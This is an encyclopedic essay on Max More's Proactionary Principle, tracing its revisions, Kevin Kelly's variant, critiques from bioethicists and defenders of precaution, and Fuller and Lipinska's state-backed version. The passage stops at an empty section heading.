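# The Proactionary Principle: Its Critics and Its Later Uses

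## What Max More's principle says and how its wording changed

The Proactionary Principle is a rule for deciding what to do about a new technology, starting from the presumption that people should be free to innovate. Anyone who wants to restrict an innovation bears the burden of proof, so inconclusive evidence is not enough to justify a restriction. They must also weigh the harm the restriction would do, including the benefits people lose while they wait, as fully as the harm the technology might do. The philosopher Max More wrote the principle in 2004 to replace the precautionary principle, a family of rules in environmental and health policy under which a threat of harm can justify restricting an activity before scientists have established cause and effect. More revised the text for nine years. The technology writer Kevin Kelly wrote his own version, and the sociologist Steve Fuller later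 turned the idea into a programme for the state.

### The summit of 2004

Max More studied at Oxford and earned a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California, according to his website. In 1990 he and Tom Bell founded the Extropy Institute, a centre for transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. The Institute had no official politics, but Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* noted that many of its supporters leaned libertarian. In February 2004 it held the Vital Progress Summit, a two-week online debate with keynote statements from the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, among others.

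The summit set out to answer the President's Council on Bioethics' *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report to the US president on drugs and genetic techniques that go beyond healing the sick. The day before the debate opened, the Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) promised a "ProActionary Statement" against both the Council's report and the use of the precautionary principle to turn the public against biotechnology, so at least the word was older than the discussion. More's principle addressed only the second target. His 2004 text does not mention the Council, and it draws most of its examples from pesticides, chlorine and modified crops. His rule about who must prove what does not answer the Council's questions about what people want from biotechnology and whether it serves a good life, which The New Atlantis (2004) explained when it introduced a symposium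 on the report.

### The rule More wanted to replace

There are good historical reasons for precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger to the lungs because it was unproven, and by the time proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. But there is no single agreed precautionary rule, and the two most quoted formulations differ considerably.

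The older version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and forbids governments to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". It does not mention the burden of proof. The other version comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists that the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened in January 1998 and recorded in its *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). This version applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, sets no condition about cost, and places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity.

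Suppose thin evidence suggests that a new detergent could discolour a river for a few days each summer. Rio's Principle 15 does not apply, since the damage is neither serious nor irreversible. Under Wingspread, officials should take measures, and the manufacturer has to show that they are unnecessary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that Rio only removes an excuse for inaction, whereas Wingspread calls for action.

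In the 2004 draft of *The Proactionary Principle*, More sorts the formulations of the precautionary principle along much the same lines and finds them all inadequate. He also presents an "alternative formulation" alongside Wingspread, without giving a source, that would permit no new technology until science had proved it harmless. Neither Rio nor Wingspread goes that far, and some of his objections apply much more strongly to this third version than to the other two.

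### The case against precaution

In the 2004 draft, More makes six objections to the precautionary principle. He argues that people who apply it imagine the worst case for a technology but not the harm of doing without it. They divert money and attention from established dangers to speculative ones. They treat restrictions as harmless, although a restriction that slows the economy lowers living standards, which tends to worsen health. They overlook benefits and judge natural risks too leniently. The biochemist Bruce Ames showed that almost all human exposure to dangerous chemicals comes from natural ones, yet the public fears synthetic ones. By reversing the burden of proof, they portray innovators as reckless and avoid having to find evidence themselves. Finally, they depart from the common law, which holds people liable for injuries in proportion to the foreseeable risk. More compares a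 precautionary ban to a preliminary injunction that no court has examined.

The list gets its force from a claim More makes in passing under the fourth objection, that the risks of stagnation are at least as real as the risks of advance. Infection, famine and ageing go on killing people while a regulator deliberates. If More is right, inaction is also risky, and a rule that demands proof only from the innovator is biased towards inaction.

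More's *Perils, Part 6* (2010), an essay on his blog, illustrates this with three examples. By his figures, Chagas' disease, an insect-borne infection, had reached 12 to 18 million people in Latin America and was killing 50,000 a year. There was no vaccine or cure, but scientists hoped to fight it with genetically modified insects and bacteria. A government that forbids their release for fear of unproven ecological harm also has deaths to account for. After a patient died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, More says, the US Food and Drug Administration reacted so strongly that it set the field back by years. He says it could have tightened informed consent and added safeguards without halting research. His most telling example is perhaps the regulation of crops. Over five decades, breeders brought between one and two thousand plant varieties to market after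 scrambling their genes with radiation or toxic chemicals, almost without regulation. Regulators then demanded case-by-case review of gene-spliced plants, even though gene splicing is more precise.

Another argument is that a ban prevents the trials that would settle the doubts behind it, so the reason for the ban remains. Researchers discovered some blood groups, for example, only by giving transfusions.

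These are good arguments against bad regulation, but how far they count against the precautionary principle depends on the version. The third objection is much weaker against the Rio version, which requires measures to be cost-effective, and the fifth does not apply to it at all. More partly conceded the fourth in a July 2005 lecture, published as More (2006), where he allowed that the principle does not explicitly favour nature over humanity and does so only in the way people use it. His examples are also one-sided, since none resembles asbestos, where waiting for proof harmed the people who breathed it in.

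### The seven clauses of the first draft

More's draft was in circulation by May 2004. After a short preamble it has seven clauses, which in outline run as follows.

1. Freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, so the burden of proof belongs to those who propose restrictions.
2. Judge risks by the available science, not by popular perception, and allow for common biases in reasoning.
3. Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.
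4. Hold technological and natural risks to the same standard, and give full weight to a technology's benefits.
5. Estimate the opportunity cost of giving the technology up, meaning the benefits lost, together with the costs and risks of its substitutes.
6. Consider restrictions only where the possible harm has both significant probability and severity. If the activity also brings benefits, discount the harm by how feasible it is to adapt to it. Keep any restriction in proportion to the probable effects.
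7. In choosing among restrictions, put human and other intelligent life before other species, human health before the environment (within reason), and immediate threats before distant ones. Prefer the measure with the highest expected value, giving priority to more certain threats over less certain ones and to irreversible or persistent impacts over transient ones.

The sixth clause is the most important, and it is stricter towards regulators than it looks. A reader, Stephen Gordon, unintentionally showed this in a comment on *The Proactionary Principle*, a Fight Aging! blog post that welcomed the draft. To explain what More meant by the common-law approach, Gordon cited the test for negligence that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a reasonable person takes a precaution if the burden of preventing a harm, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the harm, *P*,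 multiplied by the loss, *L*.

For example, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $10 billion loss has an expected cost of $1 million, so Hand's formula favours spending $200,000 to prevent it. Clause 6 may prevent this comparison, because it requires the harm to pass a separate test of probability before anyone considers a restriction, however large the loss. More does not define "significant", so a reader could set the bar very low and remove the problem. Read literally, though, his rule is more permissive than the common law he appeals to, and it screens out the improbable disasters that matter to critics who argue from ruin, a loss so large and irreversible that no later gain makes up for it.

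In clause 7, More does not say which consideration gives way when his priorities conflict. For example, one measure to control an industrial solvent might spare workers a rash that the solvent is certain to give them this year, while another might guard against a small chance that the solvent leaves people in the district permanently infertile in forty years. More's priority for immediate and certain threats favours the first measure, but his priority for irreversible threats favours the second. If the clause is a strict ranking from top to bottom, immediacy wins, and irreversibility matters only between threats equally close in time. More also asks for the highest expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, "by" giving priority to certain and to irreversible threats. This does not settle the conflict in the way he suggests, because the calculation already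 includes the probabilities and can favour preventing an unlikely harm if the harm is large enough.

### Four revisions

More revised the text twice in 2005, once in March 2008, and again for a chapter in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), an anthology he edited with Natasha Vita-More, who had chaired the summit.

| Version | Components | Main additions | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 draft | 7 | | |
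| July 2005 | 10 | Responsibilities for developers; structured, objective methods; input from affected parties; simplicity; a trigger for revisiting decisions | |
| November 2005 | 10 | Respect for people's differing values and tradeoffs | |
| March 2008 | 10 | Restrictions as narrow as possible; a revisit soon enough to correct mistakes | Priority of humans over other species |
| 2013 chapter | 5 | Liability and restitution; tracking of products in use; warnings in preference to bans | Priority of human health over the environment; the simplicity clause; the wording on expected value |

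The first change in wording altered the tone most. The 2004 preamble listed imperatives for when somebody proposes a restriction. In July 2005, Version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) instead referred to "a range of responsibilities" for those who develop, deploy or restrict new technologies. In a lecture that month, More said the principle was not inherently biased against either innovation or caution. That claim is hard to reconcile with the principle's first clause, which still put the burden of proof on one side.

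The ten-part text of 2008, *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* (More, 2008), is the fullest statement of the principle, but some of its clauses are older. Those on affected parties and on revisiting decisions were in the July 2005 version, and More added the one on diversity of values in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a draft he sent to the Institute's mailing list that November. In 2008 he supplied slogans, the shortest being "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open", and tightened details such as when to revisit a decision. In 2005 decision-makers were to look again once enough time had passed for conditions to change; in 2008 More added that they should do so while correction was still effective and affordable.

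Two of More's 2005 additions required decision-makers to hear from all potentially affected parties and to consider every reasonable alternative, including no action. The earlier SEHN statement from Wingspread ends with both demands, in a paragraph More left out when he quoted it. By 2005 the two camps agreed on a fair amount of procedure but disagreed about who should lose when the procedure ends in doubt.

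More never changed his position on that point. When the Institute closed in 2006, the Extropy Institute's *Next Steps*, its closing letter, named the principle as the idea most worth carrying forward. The 2013 chapter reduces the ten components to five "Pro-Actions" and moves the burden of proof into the preamble, where it still rests on those who propose restrictions. The chapter keeps the test of significant probability and severity almost word for word, along with the unresolved mixture of priorities. More adds that the greater the uncertainty, the weaker the justification for major policy changes. When the proposed change is a restriction, this is close to the reverse of the Rio Declaration. He discusses extinction by engineered viruses, runaway nanomachines or a superintelligent AI, and replies that stopping progress is itself risky and that defenders need better technology than attackers,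 an idea he returns to in his later writing on AI.

### Kelly's version

Kevin Kelly rewrote the principle in The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, which predates the 2013 chapter and cites only More's texts of 2004 and 2005. He added a hyphen to distinguish his version from More's and warned that More might not recognise the result. Early critics of the car worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, which a test track can reveal. Traffic jams, suburbs, and the accumulated pollution of millions of vehicles appeared only when cars were nearly everywhere. Since no laboratory can reproduce such second-order effects, Kelly concludes that people have to try a new technology at once and keep testing it for as long as it exists, without ever declaring it "proven safe".

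He reduces the ten components to five:

- **Anticipation:** use every tool of foresight, from controlled experiments to science fiction, and imagine horrors as well as glories.
- **Continuous assessment:** monitor technologies in daily use, with attention to susceptible groups and places.
- **Prioritising risks, including natural ones:** put known threats before hypothetical ones, and count the risks of inaction.
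- **Rapid restitution:** compensate actual harm quickly and in proportion, and do not penalise potential harm.
- **Redirection rather than prohibition:** find a harmful technology a better job, as when DDT moves from spraying crops to fighting malaria in the home.

Kelly's third point repeats More's almost unaltered, including a direct quotation on natural risks. Kelly also keeps the point about losses from inaction and turns More's trigger for revisiting a decision into permanent surveillance. He drops the clause on the burden of proof, the test of probability and severity, the rules for objective procedure, and the respect for differing values. His version is no friendlier to regulators. His default is to try everything immediately, so he hardly needs a burden of proof, and he has no use for a threshold at which restriction becomes legitimate because he thinks bans only move a technology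 somewhere else. More would let a regulator restrict a technology whose harms were likely and severe enough, whereas Kelly would have the regulator look for another use for it.

Kelly seems to have influenced More in turn. More's 2013 chapter does not mention Kelly, but it shares with his scheme the label "Pro-Actions", the number five, the stress on swift restitution, the remark that prohibition rarely works and the description of daily use as a large-scale experiment. Kelly's scheme can work only if harms become visible in time and leave someone to compensate and something to redirect. His own account of the car gives a reason for doubt, because whole cities had grown up around it by the time its second-order effects were visible.

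## What bioethicists and defenders of precaution object to

More and Kelly would both let a technology go ahead while its harms are still in doubt. Critics object that this default is extreme, that it settles no actual case, that it fails when a mistake would be fatal, and that it rests on an exaggerated view of how often precaution turns out to be needless.

### A middle way for synthetic biology

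On 20 May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that it had put a laboratory-made genome into a bacterial cell of another species, and that the cell could reproduce. President Obama gave the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues six months to recommend a policy on synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms with chemically made DNA. *New Directions* (2010), the Commission's report, rejects both pursuing technology "without limits or due regard for public or environmental safety" and blocking it until all possible risks are known and neutralised. It proposes a middle position, "prudent vigilance", in which officials assess benefits and risks before and after a project begins and change course when the evidence changes.

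The Commission calls the first extreme "action-oriented" in its introduction. A hundred pages later it uses the word "proactionary", saying that the field can proceed responsibly by embracing neither the precautionary nor the proactionary principle. *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, by the legal scholars Beyleveld and Brownsword, quotes the sentence from the introduction with "proactionary" added in square brackets, but the Commission had already made the connection itself. It took its definition from a 2009 report by Erik Parens and two colleagues at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, rather than from More. Under that definition, people should consider a new biotechnology "safe, economically desirable and intrinsically good unless and until shown to be otherwise".

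This goes well beyond what More claims. He presumes that people should be free to innovate, but that does not commit him to thinking that whatever they make is good, and his principle allows restrictions in proportion to probable harm. The Commission partly concedes this when it adds that proponents have generally supported some oversight. More's best reply to the charge of extremism is therefore that the Commission rejected a cruder doctrine than his.

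Max More could also point to the Commission's recommendations, most of which he could have endorsed. It wanted no moratorium, no new agency, and "only as much oversight as is truly necessary", because it saw synthetic biology as an extension of genetic engineering that existing regulators could handle. But it asked for a reasonable risk assessment before anyone releases a synthetic organism outdoors. It also suggested building in safeguards, such as "suicide genes" that limit an organism's life, or dependence on a nutrient found only in the laboratory.

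Campaigners drew the same conclusion but disapproved. On the day the report came out, 58 organisations from 22 countries sent the Commission a letter, which ETC Group (2010), a Canadian signatory, published. They wanted a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms until somebody had studied the environmental and social effects. They dismissed "prudent vigilance" as a phrase without legal precedent, whereas several treaties recognise the precautionary principle. They also said that self-regulation by scientists amounted to no regulation. ETC Group's *Groups Criticize Presidential Commission's Recommendations on Synthetic Biology* (2010) called the result a victory for "business as usual".

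The letter is strongest on biology. The ecologist Allison Snow had told the Commission that nobody can take back a self-replicating organism once it is loose, and that one that looks weak in the laboratory may evolve to be stronger. A suicide gene makes this worse because it puts its carriers at a disadvantage, so any mutant that loses the gene will outbreed the rest. But the letter also claims that the Commission relied solely on self-destruction devices to limit environmental harm, which is unfair because the Commission also asked for risk assessment before release.

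The Commission's chair, the political scientist Amy Gutmann, answered that critics had mistaken its conclusions for a free pass. In *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology* (2011), she explained that the Commission wanted federal agencies to coordinate their monitoring and later bodies to reconsider whether the field needs special restrictions as researchers learn to engineer more complex genomes. This promises continued review but leaves open what a regulator should do when the findings are inconclusive. Gregory Kaebnick makes a similar complaint in *Carefully Precautionary about Synthetic Biology?*, a 2012 essay from The Hastings Center. He thinks the Commission arguably "tilted heavily toward the proactionary stance", because prudent vigilance does not substantially slow the field.

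Kaebnick finds a more definite compromise in a new statement from the campaigners and over a hundred further signatories. The burden of proof shifts in two steps. Opponents of a project must first identify a threat and roughly how the project would cause it, but they need not prove the connection. The project's backers must then show that the harm should not stop it. For example, someone who objects to gut bacteria modified to change human digestion would have to describe how the bacteria could cause illness, and general unease about tampering with nature would not be enough. Kaebnick is just as critical of the campaigners where they depart from this approach. They demand that people first "fully consider" all alternatives to synthetic biology, which he reads as a call for prohibition because nobody could ever meet that condition.

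### Principles as masks

In *Knowing and acting*, the philosophers Holbrook and Briggle (2013) doubt that the precautionary and proactionary principles tell people what to do. If they don't, a middle position between them isn't useful either. Their main example is hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which forces oil and gas out of rock with high-pressure fluid. In 1947 engineers of the Stanolind company pumped 1,000 gallons of thickened gasoline into a gas well in Kansas, with unimpressive results. Earlier trials had looked promising, which gave them reason to continue, and in 1949 treating 332 wells raised average production by 75%. By 2010 companies had fractured wells about 2.5 million times.

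At each stage the engineers knew enough to justify the next trial as a bet on output, but that justification left out what the fluid might do to groundwater. How much people want to know before acting therefore depends on what they stand to gain or lose. The company collects the gain and bears only part of the pollution, so it wants to start early, while a neighbour who drinks from a well wants to wait.

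Neither principle resolves this, because people applying either one must already have a view of which outcomes are good or bad. If precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, an environmentalist will use it to avoid pollution and an investor to avoid a poor return, and they will reach opposite policies. Proaction is just as flexible, since the best opportunity might be a healthy landscape or a large profit. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, is precautionary about fracking and proactionary about wind and solar power. On what Holbrook and Briggle call the cynical reading, people use both principles to make a decision taken on other grounds look like the outcome of a fair procedure.

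They add a similar argument by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 2008 that the precautionary principle "bans what it simultaneously requires". Slow and stringent testing of medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from patients who need them now. Since precautions create risks too, a rule against taking risks forbids the precaution along with the drug. This strengthens More's case considerably, because it turns his complaint about forgotten opportunity costs into a charge of incoherence. His own rule escapes that charge because he says which side should give way when there are risks on both. The argument is weaker against versions of precaution that count the costs of inaction, such as the European Commission's guidance of 2000. Sunstein has since softened his position, and *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*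 (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) notes that he admitted a role for the precautionary principle in 2021.

Holbrook and Briggle also claim that the two principles differ only in degree. They place them on a line that runs from acting on no knowledge to acting only on complete knowledge. Both ends are caricatures, since More does not want companies to spread unknown chemicals untested and no serious defender of precaution wants to shut down industry. Borrowing More's metaphor of letting flowers bloom and weeding afterwards, they say that precaution means inspecting the seeds and proaction means inspecting the flowers. In their view, More's clause allowing restrictions where harm has "significant probability and severity" is so open to interpretation that a regulator could reach very similar policies from either principle.

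They are right about the room for interpretation, but they understate the disagreement. In Kansas in 1947, nobody had good evidence about the groundwater. Under More's rule the pumping goes ahead, while under the Wingspread version of precaution it stops until Stanolind has done some tests. This difference comes entirely from the burden of proof. The company also knew what was in its fluid and the neighbours did not, so a rule that makes the neighbours prove their case leaves the research to the people least able to do it. More's later drafts also give developers responsibilities, which reduces the difference between the two rules but does not remove it.

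Holbrook and Briggle want to replace talk of the burden of proof in precaution with a public discussion of the "burden of risk", which should settle who pays for the studies, who is exposed to which harm, and who repairs the damage. The proposal is part of their hopeful reading, in which the principles give people a place to start arguing about values. They also recommend deciding case by case because, on a Kantian view, people who follow a predetermined principle are not really acting autonomously. That argument is too broad, since it would count equally against any law that binds an official in advance. An agency with a thousand chemicals to assess needs a rule for doubtful cases, and companies need to know the rule before they invest.

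### When the loss is ruin

The most serious objection is that the average return on a single bet doesn't show the danger of repeating a bet that can end in ruin. A bet that pays 100 for certain and carries a 1% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected value of 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = +90. Anyone who can cover the occasional loss should keep playing, since 100 bets bring in 9,000 on average. But if the loss is ruin, after which the player can never bet again, the chance of surviving *n* bets is 0.99ⁿ, or about 37% after 100 bets and less than 1% after 500. A smaller risk only postpones the problem. If the chance of ruin is one in ten thousand per bet, the chance of survival falls to 37% after ten thousand bets.

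The risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors built a version of the precautionary principle on this reasoning in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They confine it to harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible on a global scale. For such harm, they reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis and require whoever proposes the activity to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They leave local harm to normal risk management. Their version is much narrower than Wingspread, which would apply to a discoloured river, but much stricter than Rio within its scope. They apply it to genetically modified crops, a controversial choice that is directly opposed to More's position.

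More's priority for irreversible threats does not help here, because it applies only once a harm has passed his test of significant probability. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin could easily fail that test, and so could each of the next ten thousand activities like it. Judging each activity separately would permit them all and miss the accumulated danger. More could fix the clause by making severity sufficient on its own when the harm is ruin, and he would give up little else by doing so.

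One good reply on More's behalf is that the calculation assumes the risk stays the same from one bet to the next, whereas people learn. If the 1% risk halved with every bet, the chance of surviving an endless series would be about 98%. This reply fits his belief in learning by acting, but people can learn about ruin only from near misses, and ruin may come without any.

The other reply is that rejecting a new technology can also lead to ruin. Suppose natural pandemics carry a 0.5% chance of ending civilisation each decade, and a new technology would remove that danger but add a 0.3% danger of its own. Over a hundred decades, a society without the technology has a 61% chance of surviving, and a society with it has a 74% chance. In this case, the same reasoning about ruin supports adopting the technology. Taleb and his co-authors answer that nature has a long record of not destroying all life,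 which suggests that the natural risk is very low, and that a new technology with global reach has no such record. This answer is persuasive about life as a whole but less so about civilisation, which is only a few thousand years old.

Nobody knows such percentages for most new technologies. Beyleveld and Brownsword consider what they call extreme uncertainty, in which regulators can say only that the probability of harm lies somewhere between zero and one. They accept the usual criticism that the precautionary principle fails to weigh what people give up. Yet they think it rational for regulators to take preventive measures under extreme uncertainty if the regulators judge the harm to be worse than needlessly losing the benefit. More's test cannot work here, because nobody can show that a probability is significant when nobody can estimate it. The burden of proof then decides the case, and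 the technology goes ahead. Beyleveld and Brownsword's approach has the opposite problem. If only the size of the two losses counts, a sufficiently frightening story will outweigh any benefit, so they have to say which possibilities are serious enough to compare.

In 2006 the futurist Jamais Cascio had proposed the Reversibility Principle, an alternative to both principles that avoids some of these problems. It says that people who face a beneficial technology with uncertain but possibly serious harms should strongly favour choices they can undo. They should count the benefits they would lose by holding back, consider how the technology might interact with existing systems, and keep reconsidering the decision as they learn more. They can start without a probability of harm, provided they can judge whether a choice can be undone. A field trial with sterile insects is easy to approve by that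 standard because the insects die without offspring. A release of synthetic microbes that reproduce is harder to approve unless the suicide genes work, and Snow's evidence suggests that they might not.

Reversibility is also a matter of degree, and a technology becomes harder to reverse as its use grows, as in Kelly's example of the car. Some irreversible acts, such as the eradication of smallpox, are plainly good. Cascio's rule therefore works better as a reason for small, early trials than as a test of whether to adopt a technology permanently.

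Gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, are a hard case for everyone in this debate because they might rid a region of disease-carrying mosquitoes but might also do lasting ecological damage. Kaebnick and his co-authors discussed them in *Science* in 2016 and concluded, according to The Hastings Center's *Media Advisory*, that precaution can be consistent with support for science. For example, a government can fund research on gene drives while holding back their release.

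### Counting false alarms

More's case against precaution also rests on the claim that regulators who act on thin evidence often restrict things that turn out to be harmless. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report on early warnings. They searched the literature for cases described as false alarms and found 88. They then checked whether a government had taken precautionary action in each case, and whether later evidence had shown the action to be unnecessary.

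Only four cases qualified as false alarms: the American response to a feared swine flu epidemic in 1976, the regulation of the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and measures against Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. The paper classed most of the rest as real risks, open scientific questions, alarms that never led to regulation, or trade-offs between risks. It concluded that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

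This weakens arguments that rely on a list of famous overreactions. Critics of regulation had presumably put forward their best examples, and fewer than one in twenty held up. Two of the four that did don't fit More's story very well. In 1976 the government responded to the threat with mass vaccination, so it used a technology too eagerly, and some people died as a result. The maize scare did not lead to a ban on a promising invention.

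But 4 out of 88 doesn't measure how often precaution goes wrong, because the 88 cases are all alleged false alarms, and nobody knows how many precautionary measures never drew such an allegation. Many of the open questions may also prove to be false alarms, and if More is right about bans, some may stay open because of the restriction itself. The count also omits products that companies abandoned for fear of the regulator.

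The definition of a false alarm matters even more. Hansen and Tickner ask whether the danger was real, while More asks whether the restriction did more good than harm. A pesticide may harm wildlife, for example, and banning it may still lead to more deaths from malaria. Hansen and Tickner would class this case as a trade-off between risks rather than a false alarm, but it is exactly what More and Sunstein object to. Answering them would require estimating the benefits and harms of each measure, including the four mistakes, of which the vaccination campaign was probably the worst.

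### Precaution as a scheme of argument

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, two philosophers at Granada, try to rebuild the precautionary principle so that it survives objections of this kind. They admit that putting safety before gain is not always the rational choice, and that heroes often do the reverse. But they argue that precaution is binding because the risk falls on people who have not agreed to it. In their view, someone may play Russian roulette with his own head but not with another person's, however good the odds.

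As a moral rule, this would forbid road traffic, which kills people who never consented to the danger. Societies accept traffic because they also want cheap and fast transport. The authors conclude that the precautionary principle is a political principle for combining a community's wish not to impose such risks with everything else it wants. They also reject the attempt by Fuller and his co-author Veronika Lipinska to make innovation a moral duty, arguing that the fact that humans innovate does not prove that they should.

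They then set out a pattern of argument that anyone who invokes precaution would have to follow. It has five premises.

1. The technology is meant to produce some benefit, and it can.
2. On the best scientific knowledge, there is a plausible causal route from the technology to a harm.
3. The harm is significant.
4. There is no morally acceptable situation in which the potential victims, if informed, would agree to the risk.
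5. If the harm happened, the benefit would not make up for it.

If all five conditions hold, society should use a practicable alternative that imposes no such risk. If there is none, it may use the technology with satisfactory measures to reduce the harm. It should ban the technology only if such measures are also lacking, and the ban lasts until new evidence justifies another look. The proposal is a draft, which each community should revise through public debate.

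They apply the scheme to a 2001 dispute in which Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop British plants from discharging nuclear waste into the Irish Sea. Britain said Ireland had shown no credible evidence of serious harm. The tribunal did not mention the precautionary principle in its order, and two judges objected that Britain should have had to prove the discharge safe. Under the scheme, neither country would have had to prove how likely the harm was. The judges would have asked whether there was a plausible scientific account of how low doses of long-lived radiation could injure living things, and then examined the other premises.

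The scheme answers several of More's complaints, because it puts the benefits first, requires objectors to supply a mechanism, and makes a ban the last resort. It also works for examples from both sides. More's insects modified to fight Chagas' disease would probably pass, because people who live with the disease might well accept an ecological risk to be rid of it, in which case the fourth premise fails. Asbestos would not have passed unconditionally once doctors had a plausible account of how it damaged the lungs, since few workers would knowingly have accepted that harm.

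The scheme handles probability badly, as More's principle does, but it errs in the opposite direction. More sets a threshold that can screen out an unlikely catastrophe. The second premise here requires only a plausible mechanism, and the fifth compares benefit and harm as if the harm had already happened, so a one-in-a-billion disaster counts as much as a one-in-ten disaster. Only the fourth premise takes the odds into account, because people will agree to a tiny risk more readily than to a large one. The paper's claim to overcome the usual quarrel about the burden of proof also seems too hopeful. The scheme divides the burden into five smaller questions, but a court that cannot decide whether informed residents would consent still has to rule for one side.

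## Fuller and Lipinska's state-backed version

Max More's principle sets out when regulators should leave innovators alone. The sociologist Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska, of the University of Warwick's law department, wanted a much more active state. In their book *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014) and related articles, the state encourages citizens to take risks for science. It does not promise to shield them from the results, but it owes them compensation.

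The state-backed version keeps More's burden of proof. In *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, a Breakthrough Institute interview about the book, Fuller made proaction the general rule for innovation and precaution a "side constraint" that needs justification case by case. Much like Kelly, he also argued for haste because no experiment, simulation or clinical trial can replace what people learn by intervening in the real environment.

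### A welfare state for gamblers

Fuller made an earlier version of this case in a 2013 article for the Guardian's political science blog. He argued that officials in European welfare states think their main job is to protect people, and so come to treat low risk as a goal in itself. He added that precautionary policy relies too heavily on current science, because any model that predicts catastrophe in 50 years will be obsolete in 25. But the next model may predict a worse disaster. Unreliable forecasts therefore don't justify going ahead, though they are a reason to revisit decisions often, which More's principle already requires.

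In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014), Fuller blamed the protective outlook on the philosopher John Rawls, who defended the welfare state by asking what people would choose if they did not know their place in society. Rawls thought they would want to avoid a very bad fate, even if that limited how well anyone could do. Fuller would rather have the state prepare people to seize opportunities. He would extend to everyone the licence to gamble openly that only entrepreneurs now have. He pictures humanity as a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably" and learns from each loss.

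Individuals bear the harm from this approach. Fuller writes that proactionaries want a world where people are "not protected from the worst consequences of their actions". Those who are harmed would receive recognition for having done what they could, and damages, preferably in money. Fuller compares humanity to a gambler, but the stakes are particular people, and a volunteer who dies cannot recover from the loss as humanity can.

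### Up and down in place of left and right

The first chapter begins with the French National Assembly of 1789, where supporters of King and Church sat to the president's right and their opponents to the left. Fuller and Lipinska reduce the quarrel to a presumption that the past dictates the future unless somebody proves otherwise, which the right accepted and the left rejected. More treats the burden of proof as a rule for regulators, but on Fuller and Lipinska's account it has divided politics from the start.

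In May 2012, Fuller had suggested in Project Syndicate's *The Future of Ideological Conflict* that attitudes to risk could reinvent the old division between left and right. He thinks the axis is turning by 90 degrees, with traditionalists from the right joining communitarians from the left in a precautionary camp, while libertarians and technocrats form a proactionary one. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, he calls the two camps "down-wingers" and "up-wingers", terms he takes from the futurist FM-2030.

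In their review of *The Proactionary Imperative*, David and Meredith question whether any of this is new. Romantic socialists quarrelled with technocratic Fabians, and Whigs with Tories, long before gene editing. Politicians have also promised growth as a substitute for redistribution for two centuries, yet the left and right still disagree. They argue that technology could end that disagreement only by ending scarcity, for example with printers that make food, medicine and houses for everyone. They are right that this hasn't happened yet. Until it does, an up-winger still has to say who gets the enhancements first, and libertarians and technocrats will give different answers.

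Fuller and Lipinska had already defended a principled divide between the precautionary and proactionary principles against Holbrook and Briggle, who think neither principle can decide a case. In the email debate that Briggle, Fuller and colleagues (2013) published as *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"*, Fuller replied that a burden of proof carries assumptions about where society should be going, so a judge who presumes that fracking is good will rule differently from one who presumes it is bad. Earlier in the exchange, Holbrook had complained that Fuller and Lipinska were sneaking one philosophy into policy, with its view of the human future already settled: "we are gods, and all that".

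### Playing God

The second chapter openly presents "God-playing" as an art to discover. Its theology starts from John Duns Scotus, a medieval Franciscan. According to Fuller and Lipinska, Aristotle equated the possible with what experience makes probable, whereas Scotus counted anything conceivable as possible. Scotus also held that words such as "good" and "knowing" mean the same thing when applied to God as when applied to humans, who have less of each quality. Fuller and Lipinska take two further premises from Augustine, that God is free to create any conceivable world and that God made humans in his image. They readily conclude that humans have an obligation to explore the possibilities nobody has yet realised.

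The conclusion does not follow. A God who is free to create any world is also free not to create most of them, so a creature made in his image would inherit the freedom to create but no duty to do so. David and Meredith object that Christians have imagined God in several ways, including as a presence in nature, with humans as its stewards, and that with so many options "none is 'imperative'". Scalambrino (2014), in *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska*, is more sympathetic. He distinguishes a strong view, on which the human intellect differs from God's only in degree, from a weak one, on which it differs in kind, and he warns critics not to dismiss the book because its theology annoys them. Lynch (2018), in *After the Gold Rush*, regards the turn to theology as a retreat from Fuller's earlier, naturalistic work.

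Fuller also makes a secular argument. He told the Breakthrough Institute that a species that refuses to change in a changing world is heading for extinction. This supports taking some risks, but not necessarily those of enhancement trials.

### Eugenics and genes as capital

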